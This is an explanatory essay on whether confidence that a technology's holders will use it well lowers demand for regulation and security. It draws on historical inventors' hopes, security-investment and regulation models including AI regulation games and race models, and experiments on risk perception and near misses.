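# How confidence that a technology will be used well affects willingness to regulate and secure it

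## What confidence in good use means and how it could weaken safeguards

Many powerful technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A nuclear reactor can produce electricity and also material for bombs, and a technique for studying a virus may make the virus more dangerous. Societies respond with safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent misuse, theft or accident, whether the law requires them or owners adopt them voluntarily. How many safeguards people want depends partly on what they expect to happen without them, and the general claim is that expecting good use lowers the demand for regulation and security. For example, a government that expects foreign buyers of its reactors to make electricity may ask for fewer inspections than one that expects them to make bombs. This issue arose in the 1950s with Atoms for Peace, the American programme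 for sharing civil nuclear technology.

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could avoid the problem by developing only the good technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts his view that the parts of technology, and the sciences under them, are so intertwined that suppressing the harmful ones would require ending all technological progress. He added that keeping military science secret works for perhaps five years. If von Neumann was right, societies mostly have to live with technologies that can do both good and harm, and what people believe about whoever holds them matters a great deal.

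### Three beliefs

Someone called an optimist about a technology may believe that its benefits will be large, that its holders will use it well, or that existing safeguards will hold. Confidence in good use is the second belief, that the holders will use the technology for peaceful or beneficial ends. People who hold it often hold the other two as well, but they need not. A doctor can likewise expect gene editing to cure many diseases and still dread what a hostile state might do with it.

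Belief in the existing safeguards differs from the other forms of confidence because it takes regulation for granted. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes one version of this belief, in which nobody needs to worry about AI safety because governments will step in as they have with other technologies. The survey argues in response that regulation is slow and that AI has grown at an unprecedented pace. It adds that favouring a technology's benefits does not remove the need to build it properly, since misuse is only one of the risks. People who rely on future regulation are hardly opposed to it, but they may still do nothing to bring it about.

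*Tangled Webs of Trust*, a study of public trust in risk regulation, makes a similar distinction between trust in an organisation's motives and trust in its competence, meaning its perceived ability to protect the public. Confidence in good use is largely about motives, while confidence that safeguards will hold is largely about competence. For example, the head of a laboratory may have good intentions even though the laboratory's air filter is broken.

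People may trust the experts and agencies involved in a proposal and still reject it. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of genetically modified food in China, describes earlier research that found this in a referendum in Storuman, Sweden, on a local repository for high-level nuclear waste. The psychologist Sjöberg's explanation was that people doubted the science itself, suspecting that nobody yet knew all the bad effects. In later research, trust in the science was more strongly associated with lower perceived risk than trust in institutions was.

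### Nobel and Wright on the end of war

The hope that a dangerous invention will turn out well is much older than AI. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite and later of a nearly smokeless military powder, reportedly told the Austrian pacifist Bertha von Suttner in Zurich in 1892, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." He reasoned that once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second, civilised nations would shrink from war and dismiss their troops. Peter Nobel (2001), a descendant of Alfred's brother, concludes in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* that Alfred did believe in the deterrent effect of modern weapons. Yet Alfred did not rely on the weapons alone, since he also held that the most effective way to prevent war was joint military action against any nation that broke the peace.

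Orville Wright wrote to C. M. Hitchcock on 21 June 1917 that he and his brother Wilbur had expected their flying machine to "make further wars practically impossible". They thought governments would see that surprise attacks could no longer succeed, and that no country would start a war against an equal if it could win only by wearing the enemy out, according to the letter, which is reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*. This expectation was compatible with selling aircraft to armies. In their 1905 *Letter to Rep. R.M. Nevin*, the brothers had offered the machine to the US government for scouting and carrying messages in wartime, and scouting was what would prevent surprise. By 1917 each side did know what the other was doing, as Orville told Hitchcock, and the result was the greatest war in history, which neither side could win. In an interview that April, summarised by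 HistoryNet, he maintained that European governments would never have gone to war had they foreseen the deadlock. By 1 July he was calling for a vast American fleet of fighting machines, and a newspaper report headed *10,000 Aeroplanes* quoted him as saying that this number would end the war in ten weeks.

Both inventors expected governments to be prudent, a weaker assumption than expecting them to be good. Wright's forecast failed because governments did not see what he saw. The Diplomat (2021) attributes similar hopes to Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, and to influential physicists and political scientists after 1945. Neither the Zurich remark nor the Hitchcock letter contains an argument against rules for explosives or aircraft. These texts show the inventors' confidence, but we cannot tell from them whether it led to weaker safeguards.

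### Regulation and security are different outcomes

Regulation can mean oversight, which requires testing, disclosure or inspection but lets development continue, or restriction, which slows, limits or bans development or use. Many people want oversight but reject restriction, so a survey question about "regulation" may not show which one respondents support.

Security investment is the money and effort spent on protecting a technology from theft, attack or unauthorised use, and it can rise while regulation falls. For example, a chemical company with a valuable secret process pays for fences, guards and network monitoring because a theft would cost it a lot of money. The same company may fight every proposal to inspect what it discharges into the river, because the pollution harms people downstream. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than those who make the decision an externality.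 Owners have their own reasons to pay for security to the extent that a theft would hurt them, but preventing harm to outsiders usually requires a rule.

Confidence in good use may not affect support for regulation and support for security in the same way. Someone who trusts a technology's current holders may see little point in inspecting them but still want strong security against theft, because they don't trust thieves. They are more likely to accept weak security if they believe that nobody likely to get the technology would do much harm with it.

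### From confidence to harm

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of cause and effect:

1. People become confident that the holders of a technology will use it well.
2. Their perceived risk falls: they judge the technology less dangerous, whatever its measured danger.
3. They ask for fewer safeguards, or resist new ones.
4. Governments and companies put fewer safeguards in place.
5. More harm follows than would otherwise have occurred.

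The step from confidence to perceived risk has the best support. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* reports that people's confidence in the bodies that manage a hazard is "closely related" to how risky and how beneficial they think the hazard is, and to whether they accept it. Trust matters most where one group controls the hazard and another is exposed to it, since people who cannot inspect a reactor or a laboratory rely on trust to judge whether the danger is manageable. Awe of a technology may also make it seem less risky. In *Urges to violence*, Latiff (2022), who once commanded a US Army nuclear weapons depot and writes partly from experience, compares the pull of new weapons to a seduction in which people play down the dangers or explain them away. But he also says the makers of the first bombs felt dread as well as excitement.

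A close relationship between trust and acceptance doesn't show which one leads to the other. People who already like a technology, perhaps because their jobs depend on it, may come to trust its managers and see less danger in it. *The Psychological Process of Residents' Acceptance of Local Shale Gas Exploitation* notes that most empirical studies model trust as affecting acceptance through perceived risks and benefits, and only a few look for a direct effect. In such work, the researchers assumed the order of the steps at the start.

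Less is known about the next step, whether people who perceive less risk also want fewer safeguards. They would if they judged by expected loss, multiplying the chance of a harm by its size, but people may also want an inexpensive precaution against something they think unlikely. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, hypothesizes that optimism about innovation goes with less concern about AI applications, more support for developing AI and a more favorable view of its benefits relative to its risks, but none of these is the same as wanting fewer rules. The study also cites 2024 research that is closer to the claim, in which people with greater trust in technology corporations preferred more corporate self-regulation.

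Confidence in the people who make and enforce the rules can instead support safeguards. *Pareto climate economics* (2026) analyses climate policy choices in which effort is costly and its results are uncertain, especially for moderate efforts. Where people mistrust the decision makers, opinion about how much to invest splits towards the extremes. Where they trust markets and international agreements to deliver effective measures, opinion converges on moderate investment. The argument is theoretical and, by the paper's own account, cannot recommend any particular level of spending. Still, it suggests that trust could sustain protective effort because people are more willing to pay for measures they expect to work.

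Advocates on either side tend to skip the last two steps. Public demand becomes law only through legislatures, agencies and companies that have their own interests. Fewer safeguards also do not always mean more harm, since a safeguard's design matters as well as its presence. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which one firm builds a general AI model and another adapts it. In some cases, regulation harms both the technology and the firms. In others, minimum safety levels make the technology safer and leave both firms better off than they would be with no rules, because the rule commits them both at once.

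### Other reasons why safeguards are missing

A government may leave a dangerous technology almost unregulated because it is confident the technology will be used well. It may also do so because of competition, cost, lobbying, secrecy or ignorance, so anyone studying a historical case has to check for all of these reasons.

Competition can also lead people to weaken safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and rejects the argument that a country becomes safer by racing ahead in AI without safety measures, because the first to lead gains advantages that rivals can never overcome. The paper holds that dominance won this way turns into "cascading vulnerability". People who want to drop the rules to get ahead may have no confidence that the technology will be used well, especially by their rivals.

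Developers may also leave out a safeguard because of its cost. If it costs more than it is worth, leaving it out is a sound decision. But a safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the developer. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes this problem. In its model, a developer keeps learning about a technology and stays just optimistic enough to continue, while a regulator with the same belief would stop. They differ only in what they stand to gain or lose, so correcting the developer's optimism would not address the cause of the disagreement. The model also shows that without a hard quota on development, the regulator's worst-case losses have no limit.

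Latiff reports that the American defence industry spent $126 million on lobbying in 2018 and employed more than 700 lobbyists. They sold weapons by appealing to fear of Russia and China. The figures show how much an industry can spend to influence policy regardless of public opinion, but they are little evidence of how confident people were that the weapons would be used well.

Secrecy and ignorance are easily mistaken for confidence because they also keep perceived risk low. The public can't react to an accident that a company has concealed, and nobody can be trusting about a hazard that hasn't been discovered. People's reactions when the facts come out provide a rough test. Ignorant people should change their minds fairly quickly, whereas confident people already had the facts, or had reason to look for them, and discounted them.

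A missing safeguard does not by itself prove complacency, which means taking less precaution than the available evidence of risk warrants because of confidence. Showing complacency requires both a benchmark for adequate precaution and evidence that confidence caused the shortfall. Similarly, in research on how people supervise automatic systems, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports broad agreement that complacency involves an operator monitoring a system less often than some norm requires, with failures as a result. Without a norm, calling someone complacent is only a judgment in hindsight. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, go further and use complacency as their main example of an explanation that merely replaces one label with another and that no observation could refute. An investigator who infers complacency from an accident cannot then use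 it to explain that accident, because the reasoning is circular.

It also helps to ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports this proposal from the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones and applies it to British railway workers. A track team had a near miss near Doncaster in May 2015. They had walked back from the work site earlier that day with trains running and without incident, and they assumed that the walk after lunch would be fine too. The whole team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. This case is better documented than most decisions about national policy, because there is a safer procedure to compare with, a reason for skipping it and testimony from those involved, though they gave it after the event.

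### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models can show that confidence would reduce precaution under stated assumptions, and which of those assumptions the result depends on, but they cannot show that real people meet them. Experiments can establish cause because researchers change one thing and hold the rest steady. However, the participants usually make minor or hypothetical choices and do not write laws. Surveys reach far more people and can show which beliefs go together, but they seldom reveal which belief came first, and respondents give up nothing by saying they support a rule.

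Historical cases involve real decisions and real harm, but many causes act at once, and it is tempting to choose the cases that ended in disaster. The most useful evidence is a document in which officials or engineers gave their reasons before the decision was made, preferably alongside a similar case where confidence was lower and the other pressures were much the same. The recent record of AI safeguards is well dated and well documented, but it is short, and the companies wrote many of the documents themselves.

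## What formal models say about confidence and precaution

### The Gordon–Loeb model

An organisation deciding how much to spend on security has to estimate how likely an attack is, and confidence in good use makes that estimate lower. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses four quantities:

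- *t* is the threat probability, the chance that someone attempts a breach.
- *v* is the vulnerability, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
- *L* is the loss if an attempt succeeds.
- *z* is the additional money the company spends on security.

With no additional spending, the expected loss is tLv. Spending lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but each further dollar achieves less than the one before. In the simplest version, the chance falls from v to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. The company wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

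tLv/(αz + 1) + z

The total is lowest when one more dollar of spending would save one dollar of expected loss, which happens at z = (√(αtLv) − 1)/α. If αtLv is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the company should spend nothing.

Suppose that a breach would cost $100 million, that half of all attempts would succeed, and that α is 1 when z is in millions of dollars. The true threat probability is 0.5, so the expected loss without further spending is $25 million. Planners choose z according to what they believe, but their losses depend on the truth:

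| Threat probability the planner believes | Spending ($ million) | True expected loss ($ million) | True total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The planner in the middle row expects a total cost of only $2.2 million. A planner who puts the threat probability at 0.02 or lower spends nothing.

The opposite mistake costs less in this example. If the true probability were 0.05 and a fearful planner believed it was 0.5, the total cost would be $4.5 million, about $2.3 million more than necessary. The excess is $7.4 million for the confident planner, whose error leaves the company exposed to the loss itself. Too much fear can waste no more than the money spent on security.

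Confidence in good use corresponds to a low estimate of the threat, t, and confidence that existing safeguards will hold corresponds to a low estimate of the vulnerability, v. Only the product of the two matters in this version of the model, so underestimating either by a factor of ten has the same effect on spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can reduce its vulnerability but not the threat, though they note that it can reduce the threat by restricting access if each employee with access counts as a threat. A company that trusts its employees has less reason to restrict their access.

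Confidence reduces spending in this example because the planner decides by expected cost. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome, and they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A risk-averse planner would spend more. The example shows how a mistaken belief leads to too little protection, but its dollar amounts don't apply to protecting a dangerous pathogen or a nuclear weapon.

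Low spending is also weak evidence of overconfidence. For the two families of breach functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss and is often much lower. The well-informed planner in the example spends 16%. In one of the two families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company should spend nothing on it. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is justified only when vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A company that spends nothing may therefore believe either that it is safe or that protection is too expensive to be worthwhile. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, reports that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the model.

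The original model covers a single decision, so the planner never learns anything. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, let attacks come in bursts, as they often do after someone discovers a software flaw. Each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks, and protection becomes obsolete unless the organisation keeps paying for it. In one simulation, the background rate is 27 attacks per period and each attack temporarily adds 9 to the rate. Their formula gives a long-run average of 67.5 attacks per period, so a planner who assumed the background rate would expect less than half the actual number. They found that adjusting spending in response to attacks does considerably better than a fixed budget.

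### One misuse among many holders

A planner may be right about the typical holder of a technology and still badly underestimate the threat. Suppose 1,000 people or organisations hold a technology, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing it. Each holder is 99.9% likely to behave well, but the chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one misuse.

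If one misuse is enough to cause the loss in the earlier example, t should be 0.63, and the best spending is about $4.6 million. A planner who used the typical holder's 0.1% would spend nothing. To keep the chance of any misuse below 5% with 1,000 holders, each holder's chance of misuse would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000. Cutting the number of holders to 100 would reduce the chance of any misuse to about 10%, even if each holder were no more trustworthy than before. Someone can therefore think well of every current holder and still want to limit how many there are.

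This calculation assumes that holders act independently and that one of them can do the damage alone. If the same crisis or ideology drives them all, cases of misuse will tend to cluster, so the chance of at least one is lower than 63%, but the chance of several at once is higher. If the harm requires hundreds of people to cooperate, the character of the typical holder matters much more. The assumption that one holder is enough fits a stolen weapon or a dangerous virus better than a technology that pollutes a little with each use.

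### Too little security despite correct beliefs

A company can also estimate every risk correctly and still spend too little, because some of the losses fall on other people. The planner who correctly believes that t is 0.5 would face this problem if a breach also cost the company's customers and neighbours $300 million. The company counts only its own $100 million loss and spends $4 million. Spending $9 million would minimize the total expected cost to society, lowering it from $24 million to $19 million.

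*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) adds such externalities to the original model and shows that the socially best investment exceeds the privately best one by at most 37% of the expected external loss. In the example, that limit is about $28 million and the actual difference is $5 million. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (US Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) gives the same explanation for why private companies may underinvest in cybersecurity, and calls the underinvestment rational.

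Customers have trouble demanding better security because they usually cannot see how much a company spends on it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models this problem and shows that it is enough to make companies invest too little. In the model, a minimum security requirement corrects this, and so does consumer protection law that moves the cost of attacks from clients to companies.

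These results depend on who bears the loss, not on optimism. The two causes can also act together, as when an overconfident company that puts t at 0.05 spends $0.58 million although $9 million would be best for society. Persuading the company of the true danger would raise its spending to $4 million, but getting it to spend the other $5 million would require a rule or liability for the harm to others.

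### Distrust and the demand for regulation

In the models so far, a single planner makes the decision. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) instead models a society that votes on whether to regulate business, to explain why people in countries with corrupt governments often want more government control.

In their model, people first become either civic or uncivic, mainly through their upbringing. People can then start businesses. A business run by an uncivic person harms everyone else, for example by polluting, and the harm exceeds what even the most productive business earns. Voters can either let anyone start a business or have officials decide who may. The officials come from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else. Civic officials refuse all applicants, while uncivic officials approve those who pay a bribe.

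A numerical example shows why voters may prefer corrupt regulation to none. Suppose a business earns 0.5 on average and each uncivic business does 2 units of harm. If everyone is uncivic and entry is free, the net result is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 per person. With regulation, only the more productive half can afford the bribe to enter, and the result is −0.625. Though wasteful, regulation keeps many harmful businesses out. If everyone is civic, free entry yields 0.5 and regulation would only hinder business. With these numbers, voters choose regulation whenever less than about 73% of the population is civic.

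People's expectations then become self-fulfilling. Where people expect regulation, uncivic people do better because they can bribe their way into business and collect bribes as officials. The next generation therefore becomes uncivic and still needs regulation. Where people expect free entry, civic people do slightly better, and trust remains justified. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that it sustains itself, and a society can settle into either one.

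In Aghion and colleagues' model, trusting people ask for less regulation, which supports part of the general claim. Their trust does no harm, because in equilibrium it is accurate and there is nothing harmful to regulate. This result follows from the assumption that people correctly foresee how civic their society will be. For confidence to cause harm, the model would also have to include people who trust businesses that do not deserve it.

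Their data cover up to 57 countries. They measure distrust as the share of people who say one needs to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation mainly by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Differences in distrust account for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. After adjustment for income, education and population, a country with 10 percentage points more distrust requires roughly 15% more steps. Distrust is less closely related to employment rules, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid employment contracts. In an earlier version, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2009) report a much closer relationship with minimum-wage regulation, in a smaller group of mostly rich countries. Among poor countries, the correlation between distrust and regulation disappears.

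Data on individuals come closer to showing what people want. Aghion and colleagues used answers from tens of thousands of people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to compare respondents within the same country, adjusting for age, gender, education and income. People with no confidence in major companies placed themselves 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for more government responsibility, and were 0.4 points more inclined to see competition as harmful. Both effects are statistically clear but small. Distrust of civil servants made no detectable difference to support for government responsibility, as one would expect if people want control over business even when they doubt the officials. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

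Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing regulation but does not prove it, because they could not find a factor that affects regulation only through trust. To test whether regulation also affects trust, they studied the end of communism, when state control fell sharply in societies with little trust. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose about 12 percentage points more in those countries than in rich democracies. Distrust of other people rose only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. These measures concern strangers, companies and business permits, so they are indirect evidence about dangerous technologies. Surveys about AI itself are more useful for understanding attitudes to AI regulation.

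### Users who trust without checking

Voters in that model get the rules they choose, but real regulators may not bother to enforce them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes an evolutionary game with three groups: users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Players copy whichever behaviour has earned others more, so they don't have to be fully rational or well informed.

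In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt the technology, whether or not the regulators do their job. Let c be the cost of running an enforcement system, k the extra cost of punishing an offender, x the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe. A regulator who enforces the rules rather than ignoring them gains

−c − x(1 − y)k

This is always negative, so enforcement dies out. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, however severe the official penalties are. Everyone adopts unsafe AI if it still gives users some benefit, and nobody does if it does them more harm than good.

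Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only some of the time. In some simulations, enforcement makes developers safe, so regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing. Unsafe products then return, regulators can earn rewards again, and the cycle restarts. Users trust the technology throughout. Enforcement lapses because the rewards disappear, so what looks like complacency arises in the model without anyone becoming overconfident.

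Users can break this pattern if they adopt a system only when its regulator has a good reputation. In the main simulations, a regulator earns 4 units from adoption and spends 0.5 on enforcement, so it loses far more by driving away sceptical users than by enforcing the rules. Making a product safe costs developers 0.5, while the penalty for an unsafe one is 1.5, so they do better by complying when the rules are enforced. But if enforcement costs 5 units, more than the regulator's funding, sceptical users cannot make it worthwhile without a large additional reward. In that case, if even unsafe AI would have benefited users somewhat, their scepticism only reduces adoption.

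The benefit of conditional trust depends on two assumptions: that a regulator's income rises with adoption, and that users can tell a good regulator from a bad one. A public agency with a fixed budget would have less to lose if sceptical users stayed away. Most people also know little about how well an agency performs, though journalists and academics might tell them.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, extended this work by letting users deal with the same developer repeatedly. They define trust as checking less often, since every check takes time or money. In their main numerical example, which has ten rounds, a developer earns 4 units per round from adoption and pays 0.5 for safety. If the penalty for unsafe conduct is only 0.1, a developer whose users trust unconditionally and never check earns more by being unsafe (3.9 per round) than by being safe (3.5). Safety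 is more profitable when users check every time and leave after the first bad experience, because an unsafe developer then makes only one sale, worth 0.39 per round when averaged over all ten.

Over the long run, the model settles into one of three patterns:

- Developers make unsafe AI and users avoid it.
- Developers make unsafe AI and users adopt it anyway.
- Developers make safe AI and users adopt it.

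Safe and widely used AI requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks inexpensive enough for users to make occasionally. When checks were cheap in the simulations, developers quickly became safe. When checks were moderately expensive, users saw good conduct, stopped checking and were then exploited until enough of them became vigilant again. When checks were very expensive, most users stopped making them, developers became unsafe and adoption collapsed.

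Those cycles are the closest any of these models comes to showing that confidence can undermine itself. A good record leads users to stop checking, which removes one of the reasons for the good record. This happens only when checks are burdensome enough that many users give them up altogether, not when users merely check less often. In one successful strategy, users check every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then check at random a quarter of the time. An unsafe developer earns no more from these users than from those who always check, because both catch it in the first round. When checks were little burden, this kind of trust survived and increased adoption.

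### Rivals who fear losing

States sometimes deploy a technology they know is dangerous. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The Americans had built the bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first.

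In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues model two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. In each period, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause the disaster. Winning gives a state a payoff of 0, losing gives it −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The number e, which the authors call enmity, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much a state would mind its rival winning.

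A simplified calculation shows why enmity matters. Suppose that a state will certainly lose if it waits, and that deploying now brings a 30% chance of winning, a 60% chance of losing and a 10% chance of disaster. If the state rates the harm of disaster as 1 and the harm of losing as 0.2, deploying has an expected harm of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the state prefers to wait and lose. If greater enmity raises the harm of losing to 0.6, deploying has an expected harm of 0.46 and the state takes the risk, even though it knows the chance of disaster equally well in both cases.

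In the full model, higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster and often increases it. The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. It doesn't cut corners when it is far behind, because it has so little chance of winning, but when it is closer and enmity is high, cutting corners gives it a real chance. It may become more cautious once it has caught up. With moderate enmity, the risk instead rises when the two states draw level.

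Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states respond by using more powerful versions of it. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, it becomes possible that neither deploys that version. Safety research that reduces the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. As the general claim would predict, the states become bolder because they think the technology is safer. They are right about that, but each neglects the harm that a disaster would do to the other. Larger improvements do reduce the danger, as do further improvements to a technology that states would already deploy at full power.

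In this model, fear of a rival drives early deployment, and confidence in good use would reduce that fear. A state that expected its rival to use the technology well would lose less by coming second, so e would be lower and the state would have less reason to hurry. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. They think Britain probably wouldn't sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

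## What experiments show about benefits, near misses and fear

In Gordon and Loeb's model, it follows mathematically that a planner who lowers the estimate of the threat spends less. Experiments can show whether real people also want fewer precautions when a technology seems safer. Most of the relevant experiments measured ratings and opinions. A few measured what people did with their money or whether they signed something, and none could measure what a government did.

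### One feeling for both risk and benefit

The more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they tend to think it is. Across real technologies, however, risk and benefit probably rise together, if they are connected at all, because societies rarely tolerate something that is both very dangerous and nearly useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explained people's judgments by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people base their ratings of both risk and benefit on one overall feeling. Someone who feels good about X-rays, for instance, will rate their benefits high and their risks low without looking closely at either.

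If so, good news about a technology's benefits should make it seem safer, even if the news doesn't mention safety. In their second study, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the group, the texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that needed no imported oil, and did not mention accidents or waste.

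When students read a text about either the risk or the benefit of a technology, their average rating of the other usually moved as the researchers had predicted. For example, after students read that nuclear power had low risks, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual students were much less consistent. The rating that a text addressed moved in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted only 45% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

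The low-risk text on nuclear power gave heavy federal regulation as one reason for the industry's good safety record and mentioned that every plant had federal regulators on site. Students who found nuclear power less risky after reading it may have wanted to keep those regulators.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the study with the same texts and 1,552 participants in the United States and Britain. The averages for all three technologies were:

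| What the text described | Rating the text did not address | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Three of the four results fit the affect heuristic. The exception was the low-benefit text, which should have made the technologies seem riskier but did not. Participants rated the benefits considerably lower after reading it, so they had understood it. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about benefits may arouse weaker feelings than information about risks, or that people know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

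No group rated the technologies twice without reading anything in between, so some of the change could come from answering a second time. People who read about high benefits lowered their risk ratings by about half a point more than people who read about low benefits, a modest effect measured right after the reading.

Neither team showed that feelings cause the pattern. Efendic and colleagues note that people may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". An earlier experiment by Finucane and colleagues provides some support for the role of feeling. They gave some of 54 Australian students only about five seconds per rating, which left little time for analysis. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

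People might also rate beneficial activities as less risky just to keep their two answers consistent. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, ruled this out by asking some Swedish adults only about the risks of 64 activities and others only about the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as among people who rated both. Some of this correlation may reflect accurate knowledge, because the activities ranged from taking ecstasy to reading a book, and ecstasy probably is both riskier and less beneficial. In a second study, the correlation was weaker among people who were better at catching their own intuitive errors.

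These experiments support the idea that optimism lowers perceived risk, but the optimism they tested was a belief in large benefits. None of the high-benefit texts on nuclear power claimed that its owners would behave well. The researchers also did not ask whether participants wanted fewer safeguards. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in surveys of seven countries that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, though this is only a correlation.

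### Near misses that feel like successes

People can also become confident because nothing has gone wrong so far. A near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, ought to be a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers instead count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. They asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants gave similar ratings to the manager who had a near miss and the one who succeeded.

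In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change decisions. In one, all participants received failure data, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Avoiding disaster once should reassure people very little. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch has either a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster and considers the two equally likely, which makes the overall estimate 5.5%. After one safe launch, the 1% figure becomes slightly more likely to be right, at about 52%, and the overall estimate falls only to about 5.3%. If the engineer also finds that a part was damaged and nearly failed, the estimate should probably go up.

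Near misses therefore pose a different problem from the one in Bashir and colleagues' model, where users stop checking a developer whose good record is, at least for a while, evidence of good conduct. After a near miss, the record looks just as good but is the result of luck.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. If a hurricane turns away from a town at the last moment, residents who see a disaster that did not occur may underestimate the next storm and prepare less. Those who see a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions. An organisation could therefore encourage precautions by reporting how close an event came to disaster, instead of only recording that nobody was hurt.

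These experiments concern confidence that accidents won't happen, as when the Doncaster track team expected a walk that had been uneventful before to be uneventful again. They are less informative about trust in people's intentions. For example, a country that narrowly avoids an accidental missile launch learns about its warning systems but not much about whether its rivals are peaceful.

### When a technical remedy is available

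People may accept that a technology is causing harm and still neglect precautions because they think a technical remedy is likely. Climate researchers worry about this with solar geoengineering, particularly the injection of fine particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If people think the particles could solve the problem, they may make less effort to cut emissions, which researchers call risk compensation.

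Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested whether learning about aerosol injection makes people do less to cut emissions. The final sample was 658 Germans. Everyone read about climate change and two responses to it, cutting emissions and adapting. One group read nothing more, while another also read about the risks and benefits of injecting particles into the atmosphere. A third group read extra material on future climate change, so the researchers could check whether a longer text had an effect by itself. Each participant then had €10 in real money to spend on carbon offsets, at €1 for each 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and could keep the rest.

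The group that read about geoengineering bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.22 for the group with extra climate material and 4.00 for the group with the basic text. These differences could be due to chance. But after Merk and colleagues adjusted for education, feelings of moral obligation and other characteristics, the geoengineering text increased purchases by 0.77 offsets, which is unlikely to be chance. The extra climate material made almost no difference. Participants who thought geoengineering would be effective did not buy fewer offsets, even though they had the best excuse to save their money.

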